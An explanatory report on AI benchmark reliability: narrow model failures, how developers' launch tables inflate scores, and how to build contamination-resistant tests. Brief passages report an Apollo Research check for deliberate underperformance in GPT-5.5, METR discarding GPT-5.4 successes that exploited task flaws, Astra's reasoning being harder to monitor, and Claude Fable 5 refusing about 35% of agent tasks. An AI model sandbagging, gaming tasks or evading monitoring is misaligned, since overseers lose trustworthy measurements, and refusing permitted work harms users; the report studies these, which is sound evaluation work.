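The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock* reported the first ClockBench results in 2025, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.3% and GPT-5 scored 8.4%. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the top model had reached 50.1%, compared with 90.1% for people. Agarwal (2026), in *AI models can correctly read analogue clocks only 50% of time*, identifies that model as GPT-5.4 at high effort. No public ClockBench scores appear to exist for GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4.

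The best evidence on newer models is a by-product of research on drawing clocks. In *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding*, Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator to draw a clock at a requested time. To check the drawings, they collected time readings from GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and ItsAboutTime, a small program built only to read clocks. A reading counted as a match if it put both hands within 6 degrees of their requested positions, which is one minute for the minute hand.

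| Reader | Match on quarter hours | Match on other times |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 71.8% | 50.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.1% | 46.7% |
| ItsAboutTime | 77.7% | 77.6% |

The generator sometimes drew the wrong time, so even a perfect reader would score below 100%. Three people who read 100 of the quarter-hour drawings matched the requested time in 75.3% of their readings, only slightly more often than GPT-5.6. But the two large models scored 16 to 21 points lower on times like 4:23 than on quarter hours, while the small program's score didn't change. The drawings of these times were therefore probably as accurate as the quarter-hour drawings, and the large models were worse at reading them.

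Rounding could account for part of the drop. A model that reads 4:23 as 4:25 is two minutes off and fails, though many people would accept the answer. The models also had to reply with the time alone and had at most 512 or 1,024 tokens, so the test may not show their best performance.

### Simple pictures, and the mistakes people make

Kelly and colleagues had four people answer each candidate question for their exam, using only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad. On the 136 original questions kept in the final set, they were right 90.8% of the time. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts.

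The models scored higher than the people, even though the question selection favored the people. The team kept a question only if at least three of the four people got it right and at least one of the models used for screening got it wrong. The comparison isn't exact, because the people answered only the original questions, while the models also answered three variations of each.

People sometimes fail these tasks too, but the models' failures are striking because few people would make the same mistakes and because some of them recur. The five best models had, on average, an 85.8% chance of getting all sixteen attempts at a group of related questions right. Nobody measured people this way, so there is no comparable human figure.

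Errors in visual perception made up 73% of the models' wrong answers. Models are still getting better at understanding images, however. Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding*, from June 2026, reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 consistently solved many image problems that the best models could not solve a year earlier. It also says their geometric reasoning is about as good as a young child's.

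### Unstated problems and unknown answers

*EnigmaForge* gives the clearest case of a very recent model doing badly. A model succeeds only if it gets every fact right and takes the required action. Claude Opus 5.5 came second of all the models at reconstructing the facts of the stories, but it succeeded only 22.0% of the time when it wasn't told what the problem was. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 80.1% of the time under the same condition, and telling it the problem made no difference.

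The gap shows that understanding a situation and acting on it are separate skills, or at least habits. A model that waits for instructions would also score low, and people in an office often prefer an assistant that asks first. Most people might not find these stories easy, either.

Whether models are getting better at admitting ignorance is hard to judge from a single score. Claude Fable 5 scored 40 on AA-Omniscience, seven points above the previous leader, but Artificial Analysis attributes the gain mainly to higher accuracy, which doesn't show that the model was better at recognizing what it didn't know. A tester could measure that by calculating how often the model declined to answer, out of all the questions it didn't get right. In Golsefid's tests, described earlier, models usually noticed missing information but rarely an impossible premise, so the tester should report this rate separately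 for each kind of question.

### Proposed causes

#### Habits learned from common examples

This explanation has the strongest evidence. Watch advertisements usually show the time as 10:10, and *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025) found that many models give that answer whatever the clock shows. Qwen2.5-VL-72B did so for 72.9% of real-world clock images, and GPT-5 for more than 20%, although few of the clocks showed 10:10. Image generators also favor this time. When Güzelant and colleagues requested a variety of times, 47.0% of the readable clocks from Google's Nano Banana showed 10:10.

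*The Model Says Walk* (2026) describes a similar test for the car wash. It measured how strongly a model leans toward walking:

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

A positive s means the model favors walking. The researchers varied the distance in the car wash question and in a control question about going to a coffee shop. The car has to be at the car wash however far away it is, so s should not change with distance in that question. In all seven models, however, s changed with distance in much the same way for both trips. Mentioning the car wash lowered s by roughly the same amount at every distance, which made driving more favored. The models did respond to the purpose of the trip, but they weighed it against distance when the purpose alone should have determined the answer.

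One of the seven models, GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving in all six wordings of the car wash question. In Wunderlich's test, it chose driving in one of ten runs. The two tests used different distances, wordings and methods of collecting the answer, so neither result describes the model in general.

A model can respond out of habit even when it has the knowledge to correct itself. Wu and colleagues found that models that had gone along with an impossible request could often supply the underlying fact when asked about it without the misleading task. The surrounding prompt also affects whether a model answers correctly. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the car wash question correctly 100 times out of 100 with a short reasoning template. With the same template inside two longer prompts, it got 0 and 6 out of 20, a drop that missing knowledge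 can't explain.

#### Tokens and image patches

A model receives text as tokens, so it doesn't have direct access to the letters in a word. Many models also cut an image into small patches and turn each one into numbers, which can lose details such as the exact angle of a clock hand. If this causes the failures, extra reasoning should help more with letters than with pictures, because a model can spell out a word but can't recover a visual detail it never received.

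Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped much less on visual tasks than on text and symbols. On ClockBench, the version of Qwen3-VL that reasons at length scored 14.4%, while the version that answers directly scored 39.4%. Both results are consistent with a model that doesn't receive the visual details, but also with one that receives them and uses them badly. ItsAboutTime works from images only 224 pixels wide, so the information survives at a low resolution. A tester could distinguish between these explanations by describing the angles of the clock's hands in words. If the model then gives the right time, its trouble is with the picture and not with how clocks work.

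#### Training that rewards guessing

Suppose a grader gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A model with any chance of being right gains by guessing. If a wrong answer instead costs c points, a guess with probability p of being right is worth:

p − c × (1 − p)

If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses c points and declining earns 0, a model should answer only when its probability of being right is greater than c/(1 + c). With c = 1, it should answer only if it is more than 50% sure. This shows what a scoring rule encourages, but not how much of a real model's guessing comes from it. To find that out, a developer would have to train two copies of a model under different penalties and compare how often each declines to answer.

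#### Attention over long inputs

To choose each new token, a model gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose the one token that matters has a score of 5 and n others have a score of 0. Its weight is then:

w = e⁵ / (e⁵ + n)

w falls from about 60% with 100 other tokens to about 1.5% with 10,000. Real models make many such calculations at once and can learn to score the right token much higher, so this dilution isn't inevitable.

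Song and colleagues cite work that attributes failures of working memory to this scattering of attention. They also report that older information in a text disrupts recall of later updates far more in models than in people. That would produce errors on the stock list in the table, where all the earlier counts of red pens can interfere with recall of the latest one. This explanation is plausible, but there are no results for current models, and the failure may have become smaller.

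### A lasting trait or a moving list

These results may mean that uneven ability is a lasting trait of language models. Models learn very differently from people, so there is no reason to expect the same tasks to be easy for both. Olawale Salaudeen, quoted in Stanford HAI's *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail*, thinks the traits behind a model's behavior may well be unlike those of people, even when the model imitates people. On this view, fixing the clock and car wash failures does not remove their cause, and new failures will keep appearing.

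The other reading is that developers keep closing the gaps people find. The best SimpleBench score more than doubled in about two years, and scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to nearly 100% within 2026, though the developer used its own memory settings for the final figure. Some reported gaps may never have existed. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements* (2026) reexamines a claim that models are worse than people at understanding simple statements, and argues that the original comparison overestimated people and underestimated models. With a more sensitive measure, even the old Llama-2-70B performed at the ceiling.

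The table supports the second reading for individual failures. No failure in it qualifies as persisting, and the best scores rose on every benchmark that has a later result. But these are well-known tests, which developers have the most reason to train for, and nobody has rechecked many of the other tests. The table also doesn't show that models are becoming more even across tasks. In September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 ranked near the top of *EnigmaForge* for facts but fourteenth for acting on an unstated problem.

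Deciding between the two readings requires a search for new failures, because both allow known ones to disappear. Kelly and colleagues found their questions by searching for easy tasks that the models of spring 2026 got wrong. Someone could repeat that search on the newest models, with the same rules and effort, and count how many candidate questions it takes to find each failure. If the number keeps rising from one generation to the next, failures on easy tasks are running out. If it stays the same while the old failures disappear, newer models are failing on different easy tasks about as often as before.

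## Reading a developer's own results

Developers could run that search more easily than anyone else, because they have every version of their models and can afford millions of attempts. But at launch they mostly publish a table of high scores. Even if every score is accurate, the table can make the model look better than it is, because the developer chooses what to test, how to test it and which results to publish.

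### The choices behind a true number

A developer can run sixty benchmarks and publish forty without lying, but readers can't see the other twenty results. It can also publish scores from tests that nobody else can run. Ganhotra gives the example of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI launched with a score of 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI gave no scores for rival models and didn't explain what the test contained. Anthropic and Cursor have also promoted models with internal coding scores.

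The harness can matter as much as the model, as GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores show. Reasoning effort matters too. Some developers report each test's best score at any effort level, so a customer who uses one level for all work may not get all of those scores.

The number of attempts can have an even larger effect. A pass@4 of 99% can come from a model that passes each item only 70% of the time.

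A score also depends on how the tester counts questions the model never answered. The newsletter *The Batch* reported in *Claude's Benchmark Problems* that Anthropic's safety filters blocked many science questions before they reached Claude Fable 5. The testing company Vals AI scored the model on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 scored 93.18% and ranked second when an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the blocked questions, but it scored 55.56% and ranked 94th when Vals counted them as failures. Leaving the blocked questions out would give a third score.

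A developer makes the same choices when it tests rivals' models, but it has less reason to look for the settings that suit them. The version tested also matters. Anthropic releases one model in two forms, Fable and Mythos, and gives Fable extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. A Fable customer therefore can't use a Mythos score to predict how Fable will perform in those areas.

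Most tables of scores that developers publish at a model's launch omit margins of error. A score of 70% on 500 items has a margin of about 4 points either way, so a lead of 2 points over a rival may be luck.

### How much picking the best adds

Suppose a developer trains ten equally good variants of a model, each with a true accuracy of 70%, and tests each one on 500 items. The standard error, which is the typical amount by which chance moves a score, is:

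standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n) = √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) ≈ 2 points

On average, the best of ten scores is 1.54 standard errors above the true value. The developer will therefore report about 73% for a model whose true score is 70%, just by choosing the highest score.

| Equally good variants tested | Average excess in the best score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 points |
| 5 | 2.4 points |
| 10 | 3.2 points |
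| 20 | 3.8 points |
| 50 | 4.6 points |

The same thing happens with ten runs of a single model, or with ten prompts that work equally well.

These figures assume that chance affects each variant independently on every item. Variants of one model usually agree on most items, so their scores differ less by chance. If all ten pass the same 300 items, fail the same 100 and pass each of the other 100 half the time, their average is still 70%, but the best will beat it by only about 1.5 points.

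A developer can remove the excess by testing the chosen variant once more, on new items, and publishing that score instead.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

The best-known dispute over this effect concerns Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by votes. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A statistical method turns the votes into scores, and a model that leads another by 100 points should beat it about 64% of the time.

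Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, sampled Chatbot Arena's votes from January to March 2025 and looked for unreleased models under code names. They traced 27 to Meta, all tested shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 to Google. Developers could test variants this way and publish a score only for the one they chose.

The researchers, many of them at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, then tried it themselves. They entered two identical copies of a small Cohere model without telling the site's organizers. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

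Arena, which runs the site, replied that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. It said that any developer could test as many variants as Arena's systems had room for, under a policy public since March 2024. The paper's simulations give a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 from twenty in another. Arena rejected them in a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, because the size of the gain depended entirely on how much variation the researchers had assumed. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, shrinking toward zero as new votes came in.

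The two sides' measurements are easier to reconcile than their conclusions. The identical copies had margins of about 21 points. If these are the usual 95% margins, the standard error was about 11 points. With that much noise, the best of 27 equally good variants would score about 20 points too high on average. Arena's 11 points imply a standard error of about 5, which requires roughly five times as many votes. So luck alone probably adds 10 to 20 points at first, which can change a ranking but is far below 100.

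Arena also argued that one purpose of a benchmark is to help developers find their best variant. That is reasonable when the variants really differ. If their true scores vary as much as the noise does, half of the winner's apparent lead is real.

But the argument works only if the developer releases the variant that won, because new votes can correct a lucky score but can't make it apply to a different model. BusinessGhana reported in 2025 that Meta had admitted promoting scores from a version of a model that differed from the one it gave developers. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, writes that Meta denied reports that it had artificially boosted Llama 4's scores this way. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said that the company had "fudged" the results.

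Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every variant's score and limit private tests, for example to three variants at a time. Arena instead planned that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had collected 2,000 new votes.

### o3 on FrontierMath

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. No other model had solved more than about 2%. In April 2025, Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, tested the released o3 and found that it solved about 10%.

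The two tests differed in several ways. OpenAI's Mark Chen had said at the time that the 25% came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that the model could do a great deal of computation on each problem. ARC Prize, which had tested the December version of o3 on its own benchmark, said every released version was smaller. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* adds that OpenAI's test used 180 problems while Epoch AI's used 290, and that OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness.

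If the 290 problems included all of the original 180, the new problems can't explain the whole gap. A model that solved 25% of the original 180 solved 45, so it would score 16% on the larger set even if it failed every new problem. The rest of the gap must come from the model, the harness or the amount of compute, and outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

OpenAI had offered an explanation before Epoch AI published its result. In a livestream around the release of o3, Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said that the company had tuned the released version for speed and everyday use, and that its benchmark scores might differ from December's. OpenAI's December results also included a lower score that matched Epoch AI's, as BusinessGhana points out, but the higher score got the attention.

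OpenAI had also paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI acknowledged in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems. Many of the mathematicians who wrote them didn't know about OpenAI's funding. This is a good reason to want an independent test, but it isn't evidence that o3 trained on the problems. The exact percentages also deserve some caution because Epoch AI released an update in June 2026 that addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

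### Scores that changed on launch day

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and several numbers on its launch page changed within hours. Forlini compared archived copies of the page and found that Astra's rate on an internal test for hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up) was 4.2% at 2:23 p.m., 2% at 5:20 p.m. and 4.2% again the next day. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back.

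On FrontierMath's hardest tier, Claude Fable 5.1's score went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. The tier has only 41 private problems, so these scores correspond to 36, 32 and 34 problems solved, a difference of at most four. A copy of the page that seems to be later lists 87.8% again.

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points and that it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its "best estimate of available model performance". Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford raised the possibility of "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning tests under different conditions to get higher scores. Vincent Sunn Chen, who works on benchmarks at Snorkel AI, wasn't surprised, because the model version, harness and grading are often still changing just before a launch.

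The direction of the changes is inconclusive. Some favored Astra, but others raised two Claude models' scores on a health test and doubled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a cybersecurity test. One change looks like plain selection of the higher score. A draft for journalists gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, the score ARC Prize lists at maximum effort, but the published page gave 99.9%, the score at high effort.

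The missing explanations are a bigger problem than the changes. Reuel and Hardy found that even the system card, OpenAI's technical report on the model, omits the number of items in the hallucination test. With 100 items, a change from 4.2% to 2% could easily be noise, but with 2,000 it almost certainly wouldn't be. A dated list of corrections would have prevented much of the suspicion. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 includes such a list, which records, for example, that the model did best on Vending-Bench at high effort, not maximum effort.

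### The Astra launch page, line by line

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* has 40 rows of scores and 17 footnotes, so it discloses more than many launch pages. This table covers seven lines from what seems to be the later copy of the page. "Missing" means not on the page, though the system card gives more detail on some tests.

| Line | Disclosed | Missing | What an outsider could rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3: Astra 99.9%, GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8% | Astra ran with OpenAI's harness | Sol's score comes from ARC Prize's harness, on which Astra got 62.7% | The 25 public games |
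| FrontierMath Tier 4: Astra 97.6%, Fable 5.1 87.8% | The benchmark's version | The number of problems and attempts, and who ran each model | Two public problems; Epoch AI can run the private ones |
| Humanity's Last Exam with tools: Astra 57.2%, Fable 5.1 65.0% | Astra loses by almost 8 points | Sol's score, and which tools the models had | Most of it, because the questions are public |
| HealthBench Professional: Astra 63.4%, Fable 5 60.9% | OpenAI tested the Claude models itself, with GPT-5.4 as grader | How often the grader agrees with doctors | The comparison, with a grader from another company |
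| ExploitBench (June–August 2026): Astra 39.0%, Sol 5.5% | 20 software flaws, and a limit of 300 turns that held Sol back | The number of attempts | Nothing; the test is internal |
| Internal hallucination test: Astra 4.2%, Sol 12.2% | The two scores | The questions, their number, the grader and any rival | Nothing |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index: Astra 61.2, Fable 5.1 65.7 | Astra trails three Claude models | Models from Meta and xAI | The public parts; Artificial Analysis runs the whole index |

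According to a note under the tables, each score is "the maximum at any effort". No row has a margin of error, and 13 of the 40 rows include only OpenAI models.

Readers can work out some of the missing details. On ExploitBench, 39.0% of 20 flaws is 7.8, so OpenAI must have averaged several attempts or given partial credit. According to the same footnote, Sol scored 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits. Astra's score is seven times Sol's score in the table, but about three and a half times that 11.5%.

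The settings for rival models are inconsistent, though OpenAI discloses this. On BenchCAD, a design test, the Claude scores reflect three changes that Anthropic made to the test. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, OpenAI used the official settings instead of Anthropic's modified version. On FrontierCode, Astra received an extra instruction to write clean code and avoid unnecessary files. OpenAI publishes the instruction and says it wasn't tuned for the test, but doesn't say whether the Claude models received a similar one. Even so, Claude Fable 5 is slightly ahead in both FrontierCode rows.

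A missing test is harder to notice. In October 2026, the news site EconoTimes pointed out that the launch page has no score for GDPval, which covers valuable work tasks in 44 occupations. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Artificial Analysis found Astra worse than its predecessor on an economically weighted test, banking support, scientific programming and long-context reasoning. Astra's two long-context scores on the launch page, 100.0% and 96.3%, both come from a test by OpenAI.

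A reader who saw only the 4.2% hallucination rate could also badly misjudge how often Astra makes things up when it doesn't know an answer. Artificial Analysis measured a rate of 51% on its own knowledge test, down from 92%. The 4.2% and 51% rates aren't comparable, because Artificial Analysis counts only the questions that a model didn't get right.

The page includes some unfavorable information about Astra. Astra loses five of the 40 rows, and OpenAI admits that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's. The page supports the claim that Astra is much stronger than Sol at many difficult tasks, but it gives little help in finding out which ordinary tasks Astra still gets wrong.

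### Why honest teams publish flattering tables

All of this can happen without anyone cheating. Forlini reports that different research teams at OpenAI calculate different scores and pass them to a central team for publication. Each team works for months to raise the scores it tracks, and what it learns about those tests affects the training.

Singh and colleagues measured how much training on Chatbot Arena data can raise a model's score on similar questions. When they increased the share of Arena examples in the training mix from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of Arena-style questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses a model as judge, so the result doesn't carry over to its live rankings. The experiment still shows that a developer can raise a score substantially with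 data that only resembles the test.

Teams also check disappointing results more carefully than good ones. OpenAI investigated ARC-AGI-3's harness because GPT-5.6 Sol's low score had puzzled its staff, and they found real faults. Nobody has the same reason to investigate a pleasingly high score. If a team fixes most of the faults that lower its scores but few of those that raise them, its scores will be too high on average, even if every fix is correct.

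Easy tasks get little attention for a more practical reason. When a model passes 98% of a set of simple questions, its developers can barely tell from the score whether their latest change helped, so they move on to harder questions. Finding the remaining failures takes a deliberate search. On the Astra page, only the three ARC-AGI rows come from a series of tests built around puzzles that ordinary people can solve.

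OpenAI does search for failures when it tests safety. For one test of computer use, it chose tasks to provoke harmful mistakes. Astra made them 2.4% of the time and Sol 22.0%. The same approach would work for clocks, trick questions and stock lists, but publishing embarrassing mistakes won't help OpenAI sell a model.

### When weak testing hides an ability

The opposite error is to conclude that a model can't do something when the test didn't give it a fair chance. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) calls this a measurement failure whenever the tester could have avoided it. Its main example comes from the UK AI Security Institute, which tested models' ability to attack simulated computer networks. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget, so even those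 scores are a lower bound on the models' ability.

Such an error in a sales table loses the developer some prestige, but developers also use test results to decide which safeguards a model needs, and there the error can be dangerous. Suppose a company required extra safeguards for any model that scored above 10% on ExploitBench's recent flaws. The rule would not have applied to Sol with the 300-turn limit, where it scored 5.5%, but would have applied with fewer limits, where it scored 11.5%.

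A low success rate can also understate the risk, because an attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once. If each attempt costs $50 and succeeds 2% of the time, a success costs $2,500 on average, which many criminals could afford. OpenAI recommends reporting this cost alongside the success rate.

A high score on a mathematics test helps sell a model, but a high score on a cyberattack test brings delays, restrictions and expense. Developers therefore have less incentive to search thoroughly for dangerous abilities, and even one with no wish to mislead may stop looking once such an ability fails to appear.

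A model could also deliberately underperform on a test. The evaluation group Apollo Research checked for this by giving GPT-5.5 reason to believe that high scores might block its release. GPT-5.5 still answered correctly, but in 52% of these runs its reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none of the control runs. Its correct answers are therefore weaker evidence that it wouldn't underperform when it didn't suspect a test.

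Testers who put in more effort don't always get a more accurate estimate. METR's first estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon was about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after reviewers removed successes in which the model had exploited flaws in the tasks.

To rule out a dangerous ability, testers should use the best harness and largest budget that a capable attacker might have, and turn safeguards off if the attacker could get around them. OpenAI recommends that testers run its models in its coding tool, Codex, which would benefit the company if it raises the models' scores. The same advice is easier to trust for tests of dangerous abilities, where it works against OpenAI's commercial interests.

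### What independent testers can check

Outsiders can test a released model on public items, or on private ones they control. They can repeat runs, report failures and look for new weaknesses, but they can't see how many variants the developer tried or which results it left out. They also usually can't test the exact version that produced a score published at launch.

Outsiders can't always test a model fully, even after its release. Claude Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long jobs, and the software switched to Claude Opus 4.8 partway through, recording the switch only in a separate log. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone and 22.0% overall with Opus's help. ARC Prize didn't run its private tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept the questions for 30 days.

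Independent testers are also short of time, since interest in a model peaks in the week of its launch. When Epoch AI tested Grok 4 on FrontierMath's hardest tier in July 2025, network errors and timeouts affected 8 of the 48 problems, and it generally counted these as failures. Grok 4 solved one problem, for a score of 2%. If it had also solved all eight affected problems, which is unlikely, it would have scored 19%. Epoch AI published the number of errors, so readers can make this correction themselves. A few months later, Epoch AI gave models ten times as many tokens because they kept running out. Independent tests can therefore underestimate a model even when nobody benefits from a low score.

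Testers also depend on the companies they check. xAI, which makes Grok, paid Epoch AI for that evaluation, though Epoch AI kept the right to publish whatever it found. Artificial Analysis (2026) had access to Claude Fable 5.1 before its release, with Anthropic's cooperation. OpenAI lets METR and Apollo see its models' private reasoning, which they need to look for deception, but most testers don't get this access.

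An outsider who repeats the measurement will catch a large discrepancy like o3's, but small ones are harder to find. Epoch AI has compared developers' own GPQA scores with its results, which have a standard error of 2 to 3 points. Its method flags a developer's score only if the gap is more than about 4 to 6 points, so the 3 points that a developer can gain by publishing the best of ten variants would usually go unnoticed.

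## Designing a test that separates skill from memory

Measuring an ability that developers leave out of their tables requires building a test. The stock list mentioned earlier is a good example, because no results for current models seem to exist on tasks like it. The list changes 40 times, and the task is to work out how many red pens are left at the end.

### State the ability and the claim

This test measures whether a model can keep a correct count as a text repeatedly changes it, a skill for which "long-text reasoning" is too broad a name. Before writing any items, the tester writes down a claim, such as "GPT-6.2 Astra, at high effort and without tools, gives the right final count at least 99% of the time on lists with 40 changes." The tester also records which result would refute the claim, because changing the standard is tempting after seeing the scores.

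The model has to find the entries about red pens, keep them in order, and add and subtract. A short test of each of these skills will later help explain the failures.

Many benchmarks are weak at this first step. For the construct-validity review described at the start, Bean and colleagues began with 46,114 papers from six conferences. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, screening with GPT-4o mini left 522, and the 29 experts kept 445. Of those papers, 78.2% defined what they measured, but experts in the field disagree about nearly half of the definitions. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 17.1% drew any of their items at random from a defined pool, and 32.4% compared models with people.

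These percentages are approximate. Two people reviewed a random 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged only κ = 0.524. The review also stops in 2024 and leaves out tests that companies publish without peer review, which now make up much of the benchmark table in a typical model launch.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations: define the ability, measure nothing else, choose representative items, admit the limits of reused data, prepare for contamination, compare models statistically, analyze the errors, and justify the link between the test and the ability. They apply these to GSM8K and find it a generally valid test of school mathematics. But GSM8K's makers say its difficulty comes from both reading comprehension and logical reasoning. The test doesn't measure the two separately, so a low score could come from weakness in either.

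### Choose where the items come from

| Source of items | Cost | Realism | Resistance to memorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private items written by experts | High, and rising as models improve | Depends on the experts | High until the items leak, though developers can practice on the format |
| Items dated after the training cutoff | Low to moderate | High if they come from real work | High for existing models, but it ends with the next training run |
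| Generated items with adjustable difficulty | Low once the program works | Often low | New items are always available, but a model can learn the template |
| New twins of a public set | Moderate to high | The same as the public set | High while the twins stay private |

Reusing a public set takes less work than any of these, but for some models the score means very little. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes an experiment on models that had not yet been trained as assistants. Researchers gave each model some solved questions and an unsolved one, then let it keep writing after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to write out other questions from the same test, with the answers. It reproduced 80.1% of GSM8K's test items and 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. Counting every reproduced item as a failure cuts its HumanEval score from 100% to 3.7%. That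 correction is too harsh. The model could probably have solved some of those items without having seen them, and testing it on fresh items would show how many.

#### Private items

In Esposito and Zhang's economic model, the cost of writing a test item rises at an increasing rate as the item gets harder, because fewer people can write it and check the answer. Items have to get harder as the best language models improve, so each new generation makes the next set more expensive. Esposito and Zhang also expect companies to spend too little on good tests, since a company pays the whole cost and captures only part of the benefit. Searching for failures on easy tasks avoids most of this expense, because almost anyone can write something like a stock list.

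At the other extreme, a test can use problems that nobody has solved, such as FrontierMath: Open Problems, which Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* discusses. A model can't have memorized a solution that doesn't exist, but the tester needs a way to check whatever the model proposes.

A test set can also be kept private only until publication, as in *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026). Publication weakens the protection because later models can train on the set, so the study also compared models with different training cutoffs to look for contamination.

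#### Items dated after the cutoff

*BioStudyBench* (2026) takes its tasks from biomedical papers that first became public after June 2026, the latest training cutoff any developer had stated for the eight models tested. Its makers dated each paper by its earliest appearance anywhere and rejected 95 candidates because a preprint had come out earlier. Telling a model to ignore what it learned after a certain date is not a substitute for using new papers, because models still use the later knowledge.

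New items may also be harder or easier than old ones. *HouseholdBench* (2026), which tests predictions of households' economic behavior, therefore compares matched samples of the same tasks from before and after the cutoff. One comparison uses 454 results released from July 2026 onward, just after Claude Fable 5.1's cutoff.

Another safeguard is to check for a drop in scores at false cutoff dates, where there shouldn't be one. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) does this with programming problems whose contest dates are known. The March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 scored about 5 points higher on problems from before its July 2024 cutoff than on later ones, with an interval from −1.3 to 11.5 points. But the clearest drops appeared at two false cutoffs, in April and May 2024. The researchers did not claim to have detected a leak at the real cutoff. Solutions from that spring may have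 entered the training data gradually, in which case no single date separates seen problems from unseen ones.

Dated test sets are often small. *mmJEE-Eval* (2025) compared questions from India's 2025 engineering entrance exam with those from 2019 to 2024. On the 2025 questions, GPT-5 scored 5.3 points lower, o3 4.7 points lower and Gemini 2.5 Pro 4.3 points lower, while open models scored slightly higher. With 190 new questions, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 6 points, so none of these drops is convincing by itself.

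Much larger drops can also be hard to interpret. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the original ExploitBench. OpenAI worried that exposure to older software flaws had affected the results, so it built the June–August 2026 version, on which Astra scored 39.0%. Astra's stated training cutoff is 30 April 2026, so it can't have trained on reports of the new flaws. But the new flaws may be harder to exploit, so we can't tell how much of the 61-point drop came from memory.

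#### Generated items

For the stock lists, a short program could choose the objects, the numbers and the number of changes, then work out the answer. The tester can raise the number of changes from 10 to 20 to 40 to 80 to find where a model starts to fail. The tester should also have people write some of the lists, since shop staff make notes that no template would produce.

Generated items seem to be hard to recall. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tested whether Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 could fill in a hidden answer option. All three succeeded much less often on newly generated problems than on existing benchmarks. They still guessed some options correctly, which the researchers attributed to patterns in the problems. A model could use the same patterns to answer items correctly without the skill being tested.

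#### Twins of a public set

A twin set has new questions that match the style and difficulty of a public benchmark. An early example is GSM1k, a twin of GSM8K that Zhang, Da and colleagues built at Scale AI without using language models (*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, 2024).

Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one that needed the same number of steps. Reviewers checked it, and then other people solved it without seeing the intended answer. If their answer differed, the team dropped the problem. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed all the reviews. Because large numbers are harder for models, the team then discarded more problems until the answers were about as large as GSM8K's, which left 1,205.

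They tested in several ways whether the new problems were comparable to GSM8K. People who saw four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.83% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. Fourteen people with 15 minutes for each set solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 new ones. Two models trained on older data, GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, did about equally well on both sets. The human results are better evidence, because these models were so weak at mathematics that they would have failed most problems in either set whatever the difficulty.

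Some models scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k, and almost every Phi and Mistral model did worse on it. The leading models of 2024 showed little or no drop. Models with a clear drop usually still had some skill. For example, Phi-2 lost 6% but solved more than half of the new problems.

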